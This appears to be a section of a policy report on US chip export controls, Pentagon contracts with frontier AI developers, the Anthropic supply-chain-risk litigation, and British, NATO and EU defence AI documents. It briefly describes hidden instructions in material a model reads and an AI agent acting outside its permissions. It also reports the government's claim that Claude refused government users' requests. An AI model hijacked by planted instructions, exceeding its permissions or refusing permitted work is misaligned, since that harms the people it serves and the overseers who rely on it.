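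The relaxation applies to buyers in China and Macau but not to Chinese companies' branches elsewhere. Moonshot might get H200s for a data centre in Beijing, while its subsidiary in another country would face a presumption of denial for the same chips. BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that such subsidiaries need a licence wherever they are. Crowell & Moring (2026) trace this requirement to 2023, but the withdrawal of the diffusion rule had left some companies unsure about it.

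### Renting chips abroad

These measures did not stop a Chinese company from renting time on chips in a third country. In July 2026 Asia Times reported an American allegation that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell-generation product, probably to train its models.

BIS (2026) announced a rule, effective 19 November 2026, to stop companies from avoiding the limits on chip shipments "through remote computing arrangements". An exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

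According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's chips between them. A licence may also become necessary if the owner of chips already abroad later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Operators that were already providing this much computing power have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show a shopper or viewer next.

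A cluster of 760 H100s is small for frontier training. At 40 percent of its theoretical speed, it performs about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, so it would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations and a little over one year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about four months. The November rule therefore covers much more than frontier training, including many data centres that only run finished models.

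Under one of the diffusion rule's exceptions, chip buyers in friendly countries had to promise not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model covered by 4E091. A buyer would have had to calculate how many operations a customer could perform over the whole rental. Under the November rule, a company renting out chips only has to add up the chips and find out where its customers' parent companies are based.

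The same rule extended chip license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS saw a risk that buyers would pass chips on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

### The chip provisions in the 2027 defence bill

BIS can change all these numbers without congressional approval, as it did in January. In December 2026, Congress moved to limit that freedom through the annual defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027. The bill includes language from three earlier bills, the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and had not become law as of 9 December.

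The AI Overwatch Act matters most for the definition of a controlled chip. It would ban Nvidia and its competitors from selling "Blackwell-calibre" chips to China for at least 18 months, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, but would still allow H200 sales case by case. This is close to the threshold of 21,000 that BIS set in January, since the H200 is below it and the B200 well above it. But under BIS's presumption of denial, officials can still approve sales of chips above the threshold, for example as part of a trade deal. A statutory ban would remove that discretion.

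A ban on "Blackwell-calibre" chips also needs a test that exporters can apply. If the test is a performance threshold, chipmakers can design chips to fall just below it. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, just under a lower threshold of 2,400. If the test is product generation, it could block a slow Blackwell chip but allow a fast chip from another company.

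### Copying a model by asking it questions

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "industrial-scale" distillation (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The agencies alleged that the companies had taken billions of tokens from leading American models, over millions of requests, since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

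The agencies identified the American models by brand, as variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to Caixin Global (2026). This description would cover Claude Fable 5.2, which came out two months later, and also Anthropic's small, cheap Haiku models, which few engineers would call frontier. It was precise enough for a warning to American developers to protect their work.

A control on weights can't stop distillation because the weights never leave the developer. A Chinese company sends questions to the model over the internet and keeps the answers, and BIS deliberately left that kind of access uncontrolled even in the diffusion rule. The answers are also easy to move, since ten billion tokens of text take up about 40 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick.

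Chip controls also do little to stop a company from training its model on another model's answers. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on ten billion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10^21 operations, by the usual formula. Sixty-four H100s could do that in about a day, and a Chinese company could rent that many abroad while staying far below the November threshold. The controls still affect the earlier, much larger training run that produces a model worth improving, as well as reinforcement learning, which takes far more compute than a single pass over another model's answers.

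That leaves American developers to find and block the accounts. According to Fudan University, the White House had complained in an April 2026 memorandum that Chinese entities were using proxy accounts to avoid detection.

Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. American officials had threatened investigations and possible sanctions after Moonshot released Kimi K3 that month. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* is an English translation of the Chinese Commerce Ministry's response to a question about those threats. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai went further than the officials, interpreting the accusations as a sign of deeper American unease about China's progress, especially with open models.

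The Americans don't dispute that distillation is an ordinary technique. In remarks Asia Times quoted in July, the speaker said that distilling a model into a smaller, more efficient one is legitimate, but objected to doing so covertly and on a large scale to take proprietary technology. The two sides therefore disagree about permission and scale. Neither can be determined from the finished model, so a rule against "malicious" distillation would need evidence from account records.

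### What an inspector can check

A laboratory can test a chip against its published speed, and BIS relies on this in its January policy, which requires tests before shipment. Model weights are harder to check because they are a file that a developer can send abroad without passing through customs. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, would take up about three terabytes at one byte per parameter. An inspector who obtained the file could count the parameters but would have to rely on the developer for the training compute figure.

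The advantage of controlling chips mostly ends once they have crossed the border. A chip's TPP score does not show who is using it or what for, and the November rule depends on what an exporter knows about a data centre's customers. A data centre operator can count its chips exactly and still be wrong about who owns the company renting them. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would have required exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to verify their location, extending the physical check a little further.

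Fixed TPP and compute thresholds also go out of date. As chips get faster, a TPP threshold covers more ordinary products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, already scores about 5,300, and BIS has had to make exceptions for chips that aren't meant for data centres. As algorithms improve, developers can train equally capable models with less compute, so a compute threshold covers fewer of them. Slow updates to a chip threshold mainly hurt sellers, but slow updates to a compute threshold can leave dangerous models uncontrolled, which seems the worse failure for a security rule.

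| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | The drone's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights control (January 2025, never enforced) | Covered if trained with 10^26 operations or more | Exempt, because Moonshot published the weights | Far too small |
| Chip licences | Affect where Anthropic can build data centres | Affect which chips Moonshot can buy for later models | Its chip is below the TPP lines |
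| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | No direct effect | Affects how much power Moonshot can rent | No effect |
| Distillation advisory | Among the brands to protect | Its developer is one of the accused | Not mentioned |

Chip controls come closest to affecting Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they can only slow its successors because its weights are already public. No measure in the table covers the drone's model. A developer could train it on a single gaming card and load it onto a chip with less than a tenth of the TPP at which BIS's strictest category begins.

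## Buying frontier AI for the US military, 2025 to 2026

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with four "frontier AI companies", Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Less than eight months later the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, although nobody claimed that the company's models had fallen behind.

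### What the four agreements bought

The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Breaking Defense (2025) presented this as going beyond the text generators the department already offered its staff. The announcement refers to "a variety of mission areas" but does not specify a model, delivery date or minimum performance.

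According to the Pentagon's contract notice for OpenAI, published a month earlier, the company was to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for both combat and office work. The department committed just under $2 million at the start, about 1 percent of the ceiling. It used an "other transaction", a type of agreement that falls outside most ordinary purchasing regulations and lets the parties negotiate their own terms. Anthropic's agreement was to run for two years, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

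Neither the announcement nor the notice defines "frontier". CDAO came closest when it said the four companies "lead development of the most advanced AI models and technologies", research the use of frontier AI and work on its benefits and risks. This describes the companies by their reputation, so another company couldn't have used it to work out why CDAO had left it out.

"Frontier" therefore described the suppliers and set no technical requirements for what they delivered. Nothing in the announcement suggested that Google's agreement was in doubt when Artificial Analysis ranked it seventh among developers in September 2026. OpenAI could presumably have used a small, cheap model if that was good enough for the task. A start-up selling the drone's model wouldn't have counted as a frontier AI company, even if its software mattered more on a battlefield than anything the four companies produced.

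A contract can work without a technical definition of frontier AI because it names the parties, who can settle the details between them. They still have to agree on the terms, and the dispute with Anthropic began over those terms.

### Civilian rules sort by use and by type

Civilian agencies had more precise rules by then, and those rules didn't depend on whether a system counted as frontier AI either. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued memoranda M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. Their main category is "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

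Agencies had a year to put safeguards in place for high-impact uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment and human oversight. An agency would normally have none of these duties if it used Claude Fable 5.2 to summarise letters from the public, but it would have all of them if it relied on the model to decide who receives disability benefits. The drone's model could also be high-impact in civilian use, for instance if it steered an inspection drone over a crowd.

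M-25-22, which covers contracts, tells agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier and to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. It also recommends contract terms requiring suppliers to give notice before adding new AI features. Neither memorandum covers AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence work, military command and weapons.

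President Trump's order on "woke AI", signed on 23 July 2025, applies only to large language models, which it defines as generative models that are trained on "vast, diverse datasets" and answer prompts in natural language. Agencies may buy only those that follow two principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Contracts must require the supplier to pay for removing a model if the agency cancels because the supplier broke these terms.

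Under this definition, Claude Fable 5.2, Kimi K3.1 Pro and a chatbot from 2023 are all large language models, but the drone's model is not. The definition doesn't put a number on "vast", but this hardly matters, since a model that writes fluent answers must have trained on a great deal of text. A buyer can apply the definition without looking up a ranking or asking about training compute. It is much harder to decide what counts as neutral. The order let officials make exceptions for national security systems, so it left open how far the military would have to follow it.

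### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that question for the military on 9 January 2026 in an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). The Defense Department has used the name Department of War since September 2025. The strategy was one of three memoranda he issued that day, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as setting a "wartime-speed" agenda for AI, data and innovation. Hegseth made two demands that changed what the department looked for in a supplier.

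In the strategy, Hegseth wrote that the department couldn't work with models that were "months or years old". He told CDAO to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use "within 30 days of public release", and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. The strategy uses the term "frontier AI models" once and doesn't define it.

"Latest" is easier to check than "most advanced" because it depends only on date. But a supplier can meet it with a mediocre model, as long as that model is its newest. The 30 days begin only at public release, so they do not begin for a model such as Gemini 4 Carbon while Google offers it only to selected users. The drone developer's model might never have a public release, because the developer might sell only to armed forces.

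Thirty days also leaves little time for testing. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, before the department used a new Claude model, its staff and outside cloud companies tested the model's security and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Hegseth accepted some risk, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting a model to reliably do what people intend.

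Hegseth's other demand was that the department use models free from suppliers' "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the official in charge of acquisition 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. CDAO had 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", which applied a version of the woke AI order to military purchasing.

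The lawful-use clause covers far more than frontier AI. Read literally, it applies to a company that supplies the drone's model as a service just as it applies to OpenAI. It also shifts the decision about how a model may be used from the supplier to the government. The only limits are those in law, as the department's lawyers interpret it, and those the department imposes on itself. Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons is a self-imposed limit, so the department can rewrite it.

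### What Congress asked for

Three weeks before the strategy, on 18 December 2025, Trump had signed the NDAA for fiscal year 2026. These are its provisions closest to the question of which models the Pentagon may buy and how it must examine them:

| Section | Requirement | What it covers | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A department-wide policy on AI security | AI and machine-learning systems, and the models in them | 180 days (16 June 2026) |
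| 1532 | Removal of certain foreign AI | DeepSeek's AI, and AI from other developers with ties to hostile states | 30 days (17 January 2026) |
| 1533 | A team to oversee the assessment of models | AI models the department uses | 1 June 2026 |
| 1533 | A common framework for assessing them | The same | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assessments under that framework | "Major" AI systems | 1 January 2028 |
| 1535 | An AI Futures Steering Committee | AI more advanced than any that exists | 1 April 2026, with a report by 31 January 2027 |

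Section 1512 sets no minimum size or capability, so it covers all three test cases if the department uses them. The policy has to deal with attacks such as tampering with a model's weights or hiding instructions in material that a model will read. Image-recognition models are open to similar attacks, so a broad scope makes sense for a security policy. For example, an enemy might paint a pattern on a truck to make the drone's model miss the truck.

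Section 1532 would probably keep Kimi K3.1 Pro out of the department whatever its score, because its developer, Moonshot, is a Beijing company. The section names DeepSeek and the investment firm behind it, and also covers developers with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. As with the July 2025 agreements, eligibility depends on who developed the model.

The assessments under section 1533 depend on which systems are "major". The word seems to refer to a system's importance to the department more than its rank among models. A drone model that the army installs in ten thousand aircraft could well be major, while Claude Fable 5.2 might not be if one office used it to draft letters.

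Congress also set a much slower schedule than Hegseth, allowing until mid-2027 for a framework while he wanted new models in use within 30 days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026. A department that followed the 30-day rule would have replaced most of its models several times before the 2028 deadline, so assessors would have to examine systems whose models keep changing.

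The steering committee, co-chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has the most unusual scope. It prepares policy for AI more advanced than any that now exists, including systems that approach or reach artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Congress asked the committee to forecast how such systems might come about, study rivals' progress and plan how people would keep the ability to overrule the AI.

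Like the industry definition of July 2023, this scope excludes all existing models, which suits a planning committee. The lack of a test for artificial general intelligence could cause more trouble, because if the committee attaches policies to that term, someone will have to decide whether a system the department buys qualifies.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring AI to all three million of the department's civilian and military staff. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on use and accept "all lawful uses".

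Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions: the department could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that both limits had been in the department's terms from the beginning, and that the department hadn't treated them as a security risk until the negotiations.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions. On surveillance, Anthropic was concerned that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. The weapons restriction applied only to Claude, so the department could still buy the drone's model from another supplier and have it select and attack targets, subject to Directive 3000.09.

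Hegseth and his officials saw the dispute as being about authority. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, more than four months before his own deadline for the standard clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

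Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March. The department's staff and contractors then had 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

### Two laws with two definitions of risk

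Hegseth relied on two statutes, and their definitions of "supply chain risk" differ by a few words that decided much of the litigation.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
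| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt, or "otherwise degrade" a system's function | To surveil, deny, disrupt, or "otherwise manipulate" a product's function |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court that may hear such cases |
| Outcome | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Neither definition depends on how capable a product is. Hegseth's designations covered everything Anthropic sells, from the small Haiku models to its leading ones. The Pentagon had brought Anthropic into its supply chain as one of four frontier AI companies, then removed it under laws that apply equally to suppliers of products such as network cables.

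Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the written case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum. He argued that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He cited Anthropic's refusal to drop the restrictions and its criticism of the department in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to media reports described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), that operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

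### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled almost entirely for Anthropic in August. Much of her decision concerned what a supplier can do to a model after delivering it. Anthropic had given evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it could not access, change or switch off a copy of Claude running on the department's systems, or see what staff typed into it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train and deliver a new model, which the department could test before using.

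After this evidence, the argument no longer rested on a remote "kill switch" or on Michael's theory that Claude might drift as Anthropic fed it new data. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on the department. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was about trust, because they said a company so hostile in public might not keep its models sound.

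Lin found that this was retaliation for speech, which violated the First Amendment. She also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before losing its business, that the company didn't meet the definition in section 3252, and that this law didn't let Hegseth forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

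The government's own conduct counted heavily against it. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. Lin found both the email and the agency's use of Mythos hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The threat to use the Defense Production Act was also at odds with such a fear, because using the act would have treated Claude as essential to national security.

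### The appeal court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case went on. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, again made trust the main issue and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department unhappy with a model can decline to buy it without issuing a declaration that damages the supplier's reputation, Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

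In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the government. They reasoned that, in the broader statute, to "manipulate" a product can mean to arrange or control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function can mean to decline to allow it. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude to deny some of its functions by training it to refuse certain tasks. The company's good intentions made no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

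To illustrate the risk, the judges said that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The first example looks weaker in light of the California record. The incident that government lawyers had kept raising there involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude rather than the version for national security work, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to the operation.

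The majority had a better answer on the kill switch. Even if Anthropic can't touch a delivered model, it decides how the next one behaves, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Hegseth's 30-day rule strengthens this point, because each time the military adopts the newest model, it depends again on choices the supplier made in training and has only weeks to find out what they were. If it kept the same model for five years, it could test it once and rely on it.

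Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so it should mean something similarly underhand. On her reading, Congress targeted deceptive and subversive acts, and the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the threat supported a different reading.

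The majority's reading is broad, since every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests and most commercial software has functions that the seller can limit. A separate requirement narrows the law in practice. The head of the agency must find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin had found nothing in the record to show what other measures the department considered. Katsas and Rao accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" because checking every contractor's use of Claude would be slow and uncertain. If courts are that deferential, the requirement won't protect many suppliers.

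The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, according to Bot Mutiny, but the two rulings conflict on free speech. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism, while the appeal judges found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The evidence supports both motives, since Michael's memorandum cites both the refusal and the press coverage.

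On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees, the designation stands, so the Pentagon can't buy Claude Fable 5.2 in the ordinary way, although the model led the Artificial Analysis ranking in November and Trump had told the military in June to adopt the most advanced frontier models.

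### Control over the model becomes a condition of sale

Before this dispute, buyers mostly asked how well a model performed, how secure it was and what it cost. The Pentagon now also asks who can limit or change the model, and whether the supplier will promise not to. M-25-22 had addressed this control only mildly, recommending that suppliers give notice of new features. The January strategy addressed it through a standard contract term, the designation made refusing that term grounds for exclusion, and the June 2026 memorandum added an instruction on clauses that prohibit switching off or altering a model.

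The new criterion ranks models differently from a benchmark. It favors open-weight models because the buyer holds its own copy and can retrain it, whereas the buyer of a closed model depends on the developer for retraining and new versions. An open-weight model would still contain anything its developer built in during training. Section 1532 probably rules out Kimi K3.1 Pro, but an American open-weight model would have an advantage that current indexes don't measure.

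The drone's model could also fail the test if its maker had programmed it to refuse to fly near airports, as some makers of civilian drones have done. On the majority's reading, the maker has designed the product to deny a function, even if it did so out of concern for passengers. An official would still have to find that excluding the maker was necessary, and would more likely ask for a version without the limit. But the maker would be negotiating with a department that could bar it from contracts if it refused.

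Henderson raised the same worry about whichever company replaces Anthropic, since that company would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies that had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that the ruling treats open, ordinary licence terms as if they were hostile acts. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* added that companies might become more careful about airing disputes with the department in public.

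## Other governments' defence and security documents, 2024 to 2026

British ministers want their armed forces to use the leading American models, but they can't dictate terms to the companies that make them. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes worries in Westminster about a "kill switch" and about depending on an ally that some policymakers distrust. By 2026, British defence budgets and instructions to staff used the word "frontier" but still didn't define it. NATO, the EU and China mostly used broader words. When documents from outside the United States made a review or a loan depend on a precise test, the test usually concerned what a system does or who controls it.

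### Britain pays for a frontier it hasn't defined

The UK Ministry of Defence published its Strategic Defence Review in June 2025. The review listed AI as one of nine emerging technologies, alongside hypersonic missiles and engineering biology. A footnote defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or surpasses people's ability to "understand, learn, and apply knowledge across a range of situations unaided". The review expected AGI to have profound effects on defence but linked no spending to it.

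The review ties spending to two vague terms. It calls for at least 10 percent of the equipment procurement budget to go to "novel technologies" each year, and for the ministry to shift at least 10 percent of its spending on digital platforms each year from current to "next-generation" capabilities. Its footnotes explain "dual-use" and "scale-up" but not "novel technologies" or "next-generation".

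Someone has to decide what counts towards a percentage target. Claude Fable 5.2 would surely be novel when the ministry first bought it, but its replacement a few months later might be novel again or just a routine update. It is also unclear whether a new drone with an old image-recognition model would count. An official who is short of the target in March, when the financial year ends, has an obvious incentive to count doubtful purchases as novel.

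The UK government's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) repeated the first target as a commitment. It applied "frontier" to whole fields, including quantum computing, as in "AI and other frontier technologies". By that usage, the drone's model and Claude Fable 5.2 are both frontier technology, and "frontier" is used the way "emerging" was before 2023. The government conceded that complete independence in such technologies wouldn't always be possible. It promised to expand Britain's sovereign computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. A UK parliamentary committee later found a gap between the strategy's commitments and the government's plans for delivering them.

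The narrower meaning appeared again on 10 June 2026, five days after President Trump told American agencies to adopt the most advanced frontier models, in the Ministry of Defence's letter to all defence staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). The defence secretary and four senior colleagues said they would "aim to make Frontier AI models available as soon as possible across all classifications" and would work with the US government to help Britain get access to "Frontier US models".

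The letter capitalises "Frontier" as if it were a defined term but does not define it. The promise is only to aim at something, so it would be hard to break. The difficult part is "all classifications", because to use a closed model on a secret network, the ministry needs the developer to install a copy there or connect the network to a secure service. An American developer may also need its own government's approval. In practice, "Frontier" would then mean whichever leading models American companies and officials were willing to share with Britain.

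The letter promises a regularly updated briefing on "Frontier AI capability". Whoever writes the briefing has to choose which models to include, so the ministry must have a working definition, or will soon have one. If it published a list of those models, suppliers would at least know whether theirs counted.

Luke Pollard, a defence minister, described the dependence in similar terms in a written answer to Parliament that the UK Defence Journal reported. He wrote that AI, "including frontier AI", brings both risks and opportunities, and warned about how few countries develop the most advanced systems.

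### Where the British money goes

The budget came in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan*, also from 2026. It lists four investments specifically in AI over four years:

| Investment | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery) | £100m | Planning, drone swarms, intelligence analysis, and operating where the enemy is jamming signals |
| Project FRONTIER and other enablers | £100m | "Preparedness for Transformational AI" |
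| Land AI C2 | £80m | Software to help army commanders decide |
| AI for underwater dominance | £20m | Handling data from underwater surveillance |

Project FRONTIER is the only programme in the table named after the term. The ministry describes it both as its programme for "cutting-edge AI" and as its lasting means of providing decision-support software at every classification level. The money is also for preparing for "Transformational AI", which seems to mean AI that doesn't exist yet. One budget line thus involves three labels for advanced AI, and a supplier can't tell from any of them how capable a model has to be. The contracts will have to specify that, as with the Pentagon's 2025 agreements.

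The four investments add up to £300 million, or about a tenth of one percent of planned spending on the armed forces over the same period. Total spending on AI is higher, because the ministry is also building AI into larger programmes. The plan provides much more for autonomous systems, over $6.6 billion by 2030 according to Cole and Wilkinson. Much of this will pay for airframes, hulls and engines, but many of these machines will need small models like the drone's. Britain has also arranged to train its military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, under an agreement that Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed in August 2026. This data may be more useful than access to a leading chatbot for a model that has to recognise a truck under camouflage netting.

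The UK Ministry of Defence's rules on responsible AI use apply whether or not a model is at the frontier. Its principal policy framework is JSP 936, a 2024 directive that the ministry says governs the safe and responsible adoption of AI across the department. The framework therefore covers even small models, such as one used on a drone.

In December 2026 the government also began paying for ways to avoid having to choose a single model. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) describes two contracts. The British company Arondite will receive £3.1 million to build software that lets the armed forces swap models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. Another company, Doubleword, will receive £2 million to give government access to "leading open-weight AI models" on British infrastructure for 18 months.

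If the ministry can swap models easily, misjudging which one is best does little harm, and it hardly needs a definition of frontier AI for purchasing. It also loses less if a supplier withdraws. However, "leading open-weight" is still a relative term. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a strong candidate on capability alone, but the announcement doesn't mention whether Chinese models are eligible.

### The AI Security Institute's several names for what it tests

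When the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it told the institute to focus on threats such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime. The change affected which dangers the institute looks for more than which models it examines. The institute continued to use "frontier AI" in its publications, including a December 2025 report on trends.

Ministers use "advanced AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the "latest generation of advanced AI models", after work with developers and the US government. The same press release uses the term "frontier AI" for the technology defending the government's own computers. Two pilots of this technology had already helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential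 vulnerabilities.

None of this hampers the institute, whose scientists can pick a model by name. It could start to matter if ministers use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to have serious AI incidents and near misses identified and reported, which they are considering, according to the announcement. A hospital or a water company would then need to know which systems it had to monitor. Lawmakers could avoid defining "frontier AI" by defining the incident instead, for example as an AI agent acting outside its permissions on an essential service, which could also happen with a small model.

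### NATO and the EU

NATO released a revised AI strategy at its Washington summit in July 2024. The published summary covers generative AI, meaning models that produce text, code, images or sound, which the 2021 version barely mentioned. It keeps the six principles from 2021 and applies them to AI in general, without a separate class for the most capable models. Allies also agreed to build an alliance-wide network for testing AI, partly using the test centres linked to DIANA, NATO's programme for start-ups.

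A year later, at The Hague, allies endorsed a plan to adopt new technologies faster, with a general limit of 24 months for bringing a new product into use. That is quick for a missile but very slow for a language model, for which Hegseth gave the American military 30 days. A headquarters that chose a leading model in January 2026 and took the full 24 months would receive it in January 2028, several generations late.

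NATO can move faster when it buys a finished system. In March 2025, about six months after stating the requirement, its communications agency bought Palantir's Maven Smart System, which brings together battlefield data and helps staff plan operations and choose targets. NATO needed software for certain jobs at the headquarters of Allied Command Operations, so it didn't have to establish whether the system's language models were at the frontier. It can in principle ask for better models later.

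The European Commission's white paper on defence, published in March 2025, named seven areas in which European forces lacked capability. One area combined AI with quantum computing, cyber and electronic warfare. The paper called for "military AI" without specifying a performance level. The AI Act's compute threshold doesn't apply to purely military systems, which the act exempts.

Two months later, the EU set up SAFE, an instrument offering member states up to €150 billion in loans for defence purchases, mostly joint ones. The regulation sorts products into two categories. The first includes small drones (under 150 kilograms), and the second includes larger drones and "artificial intelligence".

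In both categories, no more than 35 percent of the cost of a product's components can come from outside the EU, its close partners in the European Economic Area and Ukraine. In the second category, the contractor must also be able to change the product's design without restrictions from a country or company outside that group.

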